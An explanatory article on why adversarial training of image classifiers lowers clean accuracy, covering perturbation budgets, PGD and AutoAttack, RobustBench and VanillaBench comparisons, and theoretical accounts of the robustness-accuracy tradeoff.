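# Why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images when people are unaffected by the same perturbations

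## What are imperceptible perturbations and adversarial training?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern ones are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures tunes the adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, called weights. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could take a picture a network classified correctly and compute a change that was too faint for a person to notice but made the network give a different answer. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, the network labelled every altered copy "ostrich". They named such altered pictures adversarial examples.

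Adversarial training is the usual remedy. During training, an attack algorithm alters each picture, within a fixed limit, in the way that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered picture with its original label. This makes networks much harder to fool, but it also tends to make them less accurate on unaltered pictures. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations for this loss of accuracy.

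### Images, norms and budgets

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness between 0 and 255, so an image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes of 600 images each. ImageNet, the basis of the annual contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

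A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers, usually written δ, which the attacker adds to the image x. Researchers usually measure its size with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance in 3,072 dimensions. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use.

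Researchers generally divide brightness by 255 so that it runs from 0 to 1, which is why budgets are written as fractions. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets all 3,072 numbers change at once, each by at most 8 steps out of 255, so a brightness of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This is the standard ℓ∞ budget for both CIFAR sets on the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RobustBench*. For ImageNet, the leaderboard uses 4/255.

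RobustBench also has an ℓ2 track for the CIFAR sets, with a limit of 0.5. An attacker can spread that change evenly over a CIFAR image, moving each number by only about 2.3 steps, or concentrate it on a single number and move that by half the brightness range. Croce and colleagues took these thresholds from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same for every image within the limit. This is an assumption about how people would label the images, and the limits themselves don't guarantee it.

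The budget makes the definition of an adversarial example exact. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) starts with an image that the classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is any other image within distance ε of it that has valid brightness values and that the classifier labels differently.

### Why tiny changes add up

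Eight steps out of 255 is about 3% of the brightness range, and it is fair to wonder how so little could overturn a decision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs no neural network at all. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the image by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total:

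$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

A perturbation δ changes this score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. An attacker who knows the weights, and who wants to push the score up, raises every number that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every number that has a negative weight by ε. Each product then comes to ε|wᵢ|, with no cancellation anywhere, and the whole score moves by

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

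Suppose the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR image, some positive and some negative, each have size 1/√3072, or about 0.018, so that their squares sum to 1. With ε = 8/255, altering one number in the image shifts the score by less than 0.0006. But altering all 3,072 numbers so that every change moves the score in the same direction shifts it by about 1.74.

The attacker's shift of 1.74 is roughly on the same scale as the score itself. If the signs of the weights had no relation to the image, the score (leaving b aside) would typically be about as large as the root-mean-square brightness, and so no larger than 1. Trained weights do have a relation to the images, so this comparison is only a rough one.

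The perturbation's effect on the score comes almost entirely from its direction. If the attacker chose at random whether to move each number up or down by the full 8 steps, most of the products would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.03, some 55 times less. Random noise is therefore a poor attack. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got half of them right. It got none right when the digits had much fainter adversarial perturbations instead.

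The attacker's advantage over the coin-tosser is √n, so it grows with the length of the list. A 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers, so with weights scaled in the same way, an attacker with even the smaller ImageNet budget of 4/255 can move the score by nearly 7.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are linear enough to be vulnerable to small perturbations, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. Their evidence was a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the network's error would respond to a small change in each pixel value, keeps only the sign of each response, and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, the attack gave one network an error rate of 87.15%.

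Taken literally, though, the linear explanation is wrong. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial partner should share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which the two were in different regions and the network was more non-linear along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

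The part of the argument about dimension seems to survive. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained convolutional networks, the type most used for images, with random weights. They proved that, with high probability, a single gradient step changes the network's decision. For typical inputs, the step has an ℓ2 length of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a list of d numbers. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth components and limits on how the layers' widths change. Because the result concerns untrained networks, it cannot explain what training does, but it suggests that a network can be fragile without having learned anything wrong.

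### The training objective, and how a training step works

Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is on a given image, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 90% and about 2.30 when it is 10%.

Write θ for the network's weights, (x, y) for an image and its label, 𝔼 for an average over the distribution D that images come from, and S for the set of perturbations within the budget. Standard training looks for the weights that make the ordinary expected loss small:

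$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

Adversarial training puts the worst case inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) centers on this second formula, in which an attacker picks δ to maximize the loss and the trainer picks θ to minimize that maximum. The label y stays fixed, on the assumption that it is still correct for x + δ. Because the attacker can always choose δ = 0, the worst-case loss for any given network is at least as high as the ordinary loss.

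Nobody can average over all possible images, so in practice both kinds of training average over the training set. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network either. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

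Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any image outside the budget to the nearest image inside it.

Suppose one brightness value in a CIFAR-10 training image is 120 and the budget is 8. The attack begins at a random point inside the budget, so the value might start at 123. The network processes the shifted image, and the computer works out the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising each of the 3,072 numbers would raise or lower the loss. Every number then moves one fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2, so if the direction stays the same, our value goes to 125, then 127, then 129. That is more than 8 away from 120, so the projection brings it back to 128. The attack stops after seven such steps, and its result is used as a substitute for the worst perturbation.

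The network's weights stay fixed until the attack is finished. The trainer then computes the loss on the perturbed image, with the original label, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this process for the next images. When the first image comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point, because the weights have changed and the old perturbation may no longer be the most damaging.

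There is no proof that seven steps find anything close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested a handful of images by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, which is decent evidence that gradient methods will not easily do better. Training with a weaker attack is risky. When they used the one-step method at large budgets, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

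The extra steps take computing time. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the now common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. They also trained with TRADES, a variant of the objective that balances performance on altered and unaltered images.

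### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attacker alters them within the budget.

Researchers measure clean accuracy by counting the ordinary images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure, because an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is NP-hard in general, even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient method is known. In practice, researchers attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have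 caused more errors. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, had an accuracy of 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

A weak attack therefore makes a model look robust. Plain PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. If a network is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient of its cross-entropy loss to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model. Dividing its output scores by a constant changed none of its decisions but restored the gradients, and the attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

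Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tried AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper claimed. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its standard test.

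### The best possible classifier, and the one that training finds

The Bayes classifier uses full knowledge of a data distribution to pick the most probable label for each input, which gives it the lowest possible error. That error is still above zero when some images are ambiguous. If a blurred image has a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, the classifier labels it "cat" and is wrong three times in ten. Nobody can write this classifier down for photographs, but theorists can for distributions they invent, as Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) do in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They can then ask whether the most accurate classifier is also robust.

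In practice, a network trains on a finite sample of images and usually does better on those than on new ones. This difference in accuracy is called the generalisation gap. A model with 100% accuracy on its training images and 95% on test images has a gap of 5 percentage points. We can measure the gap in robust accuracy the same way.

Countless functions agree on the same 50,000 training images and disagree elsewhere, so the images alone don't determine which one a learning method produces. The method's preference among functions that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can represent a function that resists adversarial perturbations, but that training isn't guaranteed to find it.

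Adversarially trained networks usually lose accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared them with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. One might not expect this loss, since people usually give an image the same name before and after a perturbation of this size, and adversarial training teaches networks to do the same.

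## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

In an early comparison on CIFAR-10, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, 2019) reported that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points, from 95.2% to 87.3%. It raised robust accuracy, measured on attacked images, from 3.5% to 45.8%. The error rate on ordinary images was 12.7% after adversarial training, more than two and a half times the 4.8% after standard training.

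Both networks labelled every training image correctly, and the adversarially trained one did so even when the images were under attack. The loss in clean accuracy therefore appears only on new images, where the adversarially trained network scores 12.7 points lower than on its training images, compared with 4.8 points lower for the other network.

The 3.5% robust accuracy for the standard network is probably an overestimate. RobustBench lists a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard.

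### 186 robust models and their ordinary counterparts

One pair of networks is weak evidence, and papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary network alongside their own. Bunzel's VanillaBench makes this comparison for all 186 robust models that RobustBench listed on four tracks, published between 2018 and 2024. It subtracts a standard model's accuracy from each robust model's clean accuracy, so a negative gap means that the robust model is worse on ordinary images.

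The measured drop in accuracy depends on which standard model the robust model is compared with, so Bunzel used several. Some come from the rankings of Papers with Code, a website that collected published benchmark results. Others have the same architecture (arrangement of layers) as the robust model, or a related one if nobody had published a figure for that architecture. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points.

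| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to median standard model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to same architecture only | Gap to best, ten most robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 | −5.70 |
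| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 | −13.06 |

Robust models had lower clean accuracy than standard models in every average. Bunzel found an architectural match for 184 robust models, and only two of them had higher clean accuracy than their match, by 0.40 and 0.39 points.

The gap to the best standard model is the least informative of these figures, because it combines the accuracy lost by making a model robust with every other advantage the best standard model has. CoCa, which holds the ImageNet record of 91.0%, was trained on a vast collection of images paired with text. Bunzel tried to exclude models with extra training data, but the best ImageNet score in the filtered list is still 91.0%, so some evidently remain. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model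 of its own year also changes little, because the records are old. The CIFAR-10 record has been 99.50% since 2020.

The architecture-matched columns come closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, they show clean accuracy falling by 7.6 or 7.9 points, close to the 7.9-point drop in the 2019 comparison.

The ten most robust models on each track are closer to the best standard model than the average robust model is. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, their gap is less than half the average one. Against the median standard model without extra data, their mean gaps are 5.05 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 4.90 with the ℓ2 budget, 15.13 on CIFAR-100 and 4.56 on ImageNet. (Bunzel gives no architecture-matched average for these models.)

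Clean and robust accuracy can rise together on a leaderboard even if, for any one network and training set, more of one means less of the other. The models on a leaderboard differ in much besides robustness, and the later ones tend to have larger networks, more training images and better methods, which can raise both kinds of accuracy. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

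### What the matched comparisons leave uncontrolled

Of the 184 matches, 94 are to a related architecture, all on the CIFAR tracks. Many robust models are WideResNets, convolutional networks named for their depth and width. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for that network on CIFAR-10, so he substituted a WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%. The benchmark's figure for the WideResNet-28-10, which is much smaller than a 70-16, is 96.00%, so the substitute is probably too weak and understates the loss.

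The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to contain an error in the opposite direction. The top robust model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel places it 20.21 points below the standard model it is matched with. That implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the WideResNet-40-8's figure on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% in the same benchmark. If the CIFAR-10 figure was used by mistake, the average of −17.47 overstates the loss, and the −13.96 from exact matches is safer, though it rests on only ten models.

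Even exactly matched networks share only an architecture. The standard accuracies come from papers and code repositories with their own training recipes, which also affect accuracy. For a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel uses 96.00% and RobustBench reports 94.78%. That 1.2-point difference is not small next to a loss of 7 or 8 points. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used standard networks trained with an older recipe when a better one was available, which may be why one robust model was more accurate than its standard match.

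Differences in training data also hide part of the loss. By Bunzel's count, about a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks used additional images. That count excludes synthetic images, which another program generates and RobustBench doesn't treat as extra data. Some robust models trained on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images, while the standard networks they are matched with generally trained on the original 50,000 images.

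The averages also include some unusual models. Four of the 98 on the main CIFAR-10 track have a robust accuracy below 2%, so they lost little clean accuracy but gained almost no robustness. At the other extreme, a small five-layer network designed for mathematically provable robustness has a clean accuracy of 44.73%.

### The most robust models so far

In April 2026, the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget on the RobustBench leaderboard was a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. A variant modified after training with a method called MeanSparse scores higher against AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but an attack designed to get around the modification reduces this to 73.10%.

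In late 2020, the leading model on RobustBench had 91.10% clean and 65.87% robust accuracy. Today's leader is 6.5 points more accurate than the network of Mądry and colleagues on clean images and almost 30 points more accurate under attack. Progress has since paused, at least on the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the Bartoldson model first, and Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

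The leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the standard WideResNet-28-10 on the same leaderboard. That comparison favors the robust model, which is a far larger network and trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual training set. The fair comparison would be with a standard WideResNet-94-16 trained on the same images, but Bunzel could not find a published accuracy for a standard network of that design on any data. The leader is 5.8 points behind the best standard CIFAR-10 model.

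Two entries that combine a robust network with a standard one exceed 95% clean accuracy, with robust accuracies of 68.06% and 69.71%.

For the other tracks, Bunzel's leaders are all MeanSparse models:

| Track | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These robust accuracies may also be a little high, given what happened to MeanSparse on the main CIFAR-10 track. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* names a different CIFAR-100 leader, a WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and colleagues, probably because RobustBench ranks models by the strongest known attack and not by AutoAttack alone.

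### How the loss grows with the budget

A more controlled way to measure the drop in clean accuracy is to train the same network repeatedly and change only the perturbation budget. Tsipras and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations. Clean accuracy was 92.20% with standard training, 89.64% with a budget of 2/255, 86.54% with 4/255 and 79.57% with 8/255. Each doubling of the budget roughly doubled the drop in accuracy relative to standard training.

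Adding unaltered images to adversarial training mostly traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues left half of the images in each training batch unaltered to test whether networks did worse on such images simply because they never saw any during training. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose to 84.72%, still 7.5 points below standard training, and robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

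The same experiments show that the norm matters less than the earlier comparison of tracks suggests. On CIFAR-10, robust models on the ℓ2 track lose about half as much clean accuracy as those on the ℓ∞ track. An older version of RobustBench shows the same pattern within a single study, where a WideResNet-70-16 without extra data had 90.90% clean accuracy when trained for the ℓ2 budget and 85.29% for the ℓ∞ budget.

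But the ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations with a greater ℓ2 length. An attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, or 3.5 times the ℓ2 track's limit of 0.5. When Tsipras and colleagues raised the ℓ2 budget to about 1.25, clean accuracy dropped to 75.75%, lower than with the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The small loss on the ℓ2 track thus seems to be due to its small budget.

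The dataset makes a larger difference. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy only slightly, even with ℓ∞ budgets that would be enormous for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues measured 99.31% clean accuracy with standard training, 99.36% with a budget of 0.1 and 97.37% with a budget of 0.3, which is more than nine times 8/255. Even that loss may be avoidable. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly improved clean accuracy on MNIST, and attributed the different result to their starting weights, which made the training work better.

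In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) give a fuller set of measurements for photographs. They trained two architectures, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10, with the same settings on three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows clean accuracy for each ℓ∞ training budget, where a budget of 0 is standard training.

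| Training budget | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 95.37% | 75.42% | 78.38% | 60.40% | 69.84% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 94.67% | 69.83% | 74.54% | 60.23% | 69.08% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 93.22% | 66.11% | 71.43% | 58.17% | 67.50% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 90.91% | 61.08% | 67.18% | 55.44% | 64.43% |
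| 8/255 | 84.07% | 86.40% | 55.62% | 60.24% | 51.50% | 59.82% |

Accuracy falls at every step in all six columns. At 8/255, the WideResNet loses 9.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 18.1 on CIFAR-100, so bad matching doesn't fully explain the large CIFAR-100 loss in VanillaBench. The relative increase in error is larger on CIFAR-10, though. The WideResNet's error rate nearly triples there, from 4.6% to 13.6%, while on CIFAR-100 it nearly doubles from 21.6%.

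A large training budget can even hurt robustness to small attacks. With a test budget of 1/255, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 had a robust accuracy of 86.80%, while the one trained at 8/255 managed only 80.27%. Someone who expects faint perturbations and trains against strong ones "to be safe" loses on both counts. (These robust accuracies come from 20 steps of PGD, not from AutoAttack.)

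Hou and Liu propose a network that takes the budget as a second input alongside the image. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 version reached 93.85% clean accuracy with the budget input set to 0, and 45.16% robust accuracy with both the budget input and the attack budget set to 8/255. Both figures are better than those of ordinary adversarial training, but they come from different settings of the same network, and the user has to choose a setting without knowing whether an attacker has altered the image.

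The loss persists at budgets far below the usual 8/255. At 2/255, it ranges from 2.2 to 9.3 points across the six columns. At 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, the ResNet-18 loses 0.17 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which could easily be chance, and the WideResNet loses less than one point on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. But the ResNet-18 loses 5.6 points on CIFAR-100, more than a quarter of what it loses there at 8/255.

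## Why should training on invisible changes not hurt accuracy?

Nobody looking at a photograph would notice a change of 1/255, yet training a ResNet-18 to ignore such changes cost it 5.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. This is puzzling because a simple argument seems to show that the training should cost nothing:

1. The correct label for an image is the one people give it.
2. A perturbation within the budget does not change the label people give.
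3. So at least one function, human judgement, is both accurate and robust.
4. A neural network can represent that function, or one very close to it.
5. Training can find it from the available data.

If all of this holds, a classifier that changes its answer when an image is altered within the budget must be wrong about either the original image or the altered one. Adversarial training penalizes such classifiers, but it would not penalize one that judged images as people do. It should therefore rule out only classifiers that make mistakes, and accuracy on unaltered images should stay the same or rise.

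Several theorists had claimed that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that this contradicts the common belief that people are robust classifiers with a low error rate. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), who had measured the eight-point loss on CIFAR-10 a year earlier, went further in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. They argued that because researchers usually define adversarial perturbations as ones that people cannot perceive, people are "by definition" a classifier that is both robust and accurate, so there should be no tradeoff with unlimited data.

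Adversarial training can also be seen as a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images while keeping their labels. Trainers routinely mirror, rotate or brighten pictures in this way, and it usually helps. Raghunathan and colleagues describe adversarial training as augmentation with copies that fool the current network. That would make it the strongest augmentation possible within the perturbation limit, since a random alteration may teach the network nothing new, while the attack searches for the one the network handles worst. Milder augmentation does seem to improve accuracy, as this argument implies. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) found that CIFAR-10 networks were most accurate on clean images when trained with a little random noise, up to 0.01 per pixel value, though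 the gain was slight.

One step in the argument is weaker than it looks, because penalizing a classifier that changes its answer within the budget can rule out a function with perfect clean accuracy. Such a classifier may make all its mistakes on altered images. The premises guarantee that at least one accurate function remains, but clean accuracy still depends on whether training finds that function or a worse one.

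### Which premise could be false?

Since networks do lose accuracy, something in the argument has to give. The main explanations differ in what they reject:

| Explanation | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Some perturbations within the budget change what people see | Perturbations keep the label (2) |
| Networks gain accuracy from patterns that people do not use | Human judgement sets the standard of accuracy (1) |
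| The network is too small | A network can represent the function (4) |
| There is too little data, or the training method has the wrong inductive bias | Training can find the function (5) |
| The training objective demands more than robustness | Training can find the function (5), because the lowest training loss belongs to a different one |

Raghunathan and colleagues divided earlier explanations for the loss of accuracy into two groups. One is that no accurate classifier gives the same answers on images and their perturbed copies. The other is that the functions a model can learn are too simple to include the right one. Under either explanation, the loss would persist even with infinite data. They rejected the first because people classify both kinds of image accurately, and doubted the second because deep networks are flexible enough to fit even randomly labelled images perfectly. They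 instead attributed the loss to learning from finite data.

The existence of people would be a counterexample to the mathematical claim that robustness must reduce accuracy, but only if people keep their answers under every perturbation within the budget and are as accurate as a network. Formal versions of the argument make it easier to see how much depends on these two conditions.

### Consistent perturbations

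Raghunathan and colleagues call a perturbation consistent if it leaves the probabilities of the labels unchanged:

$$P(y \mid x+\delta) = P(y \mid x)$$

If 70% of people would call a blurred image a cat, 70% must still call it a cat after an invisible change. This condition is stricter than robust accuracy requires. A perturbation that lowered the share to 60% would violate the condition, but "cat" would still be the best answer.

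Consistency cannot hold for every possible array of pixels. You can turn a CIFAR image of a cat into one of a truck in 32 steps, changing each pixel value by at most 8 per step. If no step changed the label probabilities, the cat and the truck would have the same probabilities. Consistency can therefore hold only for images that occur in practice, and the gaps between classes must be wide compared with the perturbation budget.

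### Adversarial risk relative to a reference classifier

Suggala and colleagues blamed the apparent conflict on the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation, which assumes that no change within the budget ε alters the correct label. If two images with different correct labels are closer together than ε, a classifier that gets both right has to change its answer somewhere between them. Under the usual definition, that change is a failure of robustness even though the classifier has made no mistake.

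Their remedy was to judge a classifier f against a reference classifier g, which for pictures is human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if f agrees with g on the original image, g gives the same answer for the altered image, and f does not. The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which the attacker can find such a perturbation:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \\ g(x+\delta)=g(x)}} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big) - \ell\big(f(x),\,g(x)\big)\Big]$$

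ℓ is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. The subtraction leaves out images on which f already disagreed with g, since those are ordinary errors.

Suppose g is a Bayes classifier and training can choose any function. Suggala and colleagues proved that any f that minimizes the ordinary error plus λ times the adversarial risk is then also a Bayes classifier, for any weight λ.

Adversarial risk is never negative, because the attacker can always choose δ = 0. Setting f equal to g makes it exactly zero, because the attacker may use only perturbations that don't change g's output. Setting f equal to g also gives the lowest possible ordinary error. Since one function minimizes both terms, any other function that minimizes their sum must also minimize both. The result also holds for the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, if the label probabilities stay at least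 some fixed distance from 50%.

Even if the most accurate classifier is also robust, standard training may not find it. One reason is that there can be many Bayes classifiers, which agree on all real data but differ elsewhere. Suggala and colleagues give an example in which only a few of the input's coordinates ever vary and the rest are always zero. The weights on the unused coordinates have no effect on real data, so standard training leaves them at their random starting values. But an attacker can change those coordinates, and if there are enough of them, a small perturbation can fool the classifier on at least 95% of inputs. Setting the unused weights to zero removes this weakness without changing any answers on real data, so robustness doesn't reduce accuracy in this example, which is consistent with the five premises.

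### The margin condition

Actual adversarial training uses the older definition, in which the label is fixed and the attacker may cross the true boundary between classes. For that definition, Suggala and colleagues needed an extra assumption, the margin condition. Write η for the Bayes classifier:

$$\Pr\big(\text{some } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \|\tilde{x}-x\|\le\varepsilon \text{ has } \eta(\tilde{x})\ne\eta(x)\big) = 0$$

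The condition is that an image drawn from the distribution practically never has a point within the perturbation budget where the best answer is different. When this holds, the functions that minimize the usual adversarial objective are Bayes classifiers, and there is no tradeoff. When it fails for every Bayes classifier, a large enough weight on the adversarial term makes every minimizer less accurate than the best possible classifier. Ordinary adversarial training uses a weight of 1, which may or may not be large enough.

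The condition can hold even when labels are noisy. Suggala and colleagues tested it on points spread evenly over two squares, each with sides of length 2, whose nearest edges are 2 apart. In the right-hand square, 70% of the points have label +1, and in the left-hand square 30% do. The best classifier separates the squares with a vertical line halfway between them and is wrong 30% of the time. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 of these points with various ℓ∞ budgets. The error on unaltered points stayed at 30% up to a budget of 1, which is just enough to move the nearest points to the line. With larger budgets the error could rise, but only when the weight on the adversarial term was large.

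A case without a margin appears in Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, who derived the best possible classifier for two overlapping Gaussian clouds. For a small instance of their formula, take clouds in the plane centered at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), each with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The most accurate classifier uses both coordinates and gets 86.8% of points right. Now let an attacker move each coordinate by up to 0.5. Shifting every point's second coordinate toward the other class makes the two clouds identical in that coordinate. It is then useless, and the most robust classifier ignores it:

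| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate (uses both coordinates) | 86.8% | 67.3% |
| Most robust (uses only the first) | 84.1% | 69.1% |

No amount of data or computing would remove this tradeoff, but a missing margin doesn't always produce one. Bhagoji and colleagues showed that the same classifier is best at every attack budget if the norm that limits the attacker matches the shape of the clouds, as the ℓ2 norm does for round ones.

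Even where images lie near a boundary, the loss of accuracy may be small. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that, for two-class problems with a very rich set of functions to choose from, a robust classifier differs from the Bayes classifier by a distance of order √ε at most, or of order ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. This limits how far the boundary moves, but the loss of accuracy in percentage points also depends on how many images lie between the old boundary and the new one.

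### How far apart are images of different classes?

Suggala and colleagues did not know whether benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 satisfy the margin condition at the usual budgets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured a closely related property. They call a distribution r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. The factor of 2 is there because an attacker can change both images. If a cat and a dog were less than 2ε apart, an attacker could turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and no classifier could label both correctly.

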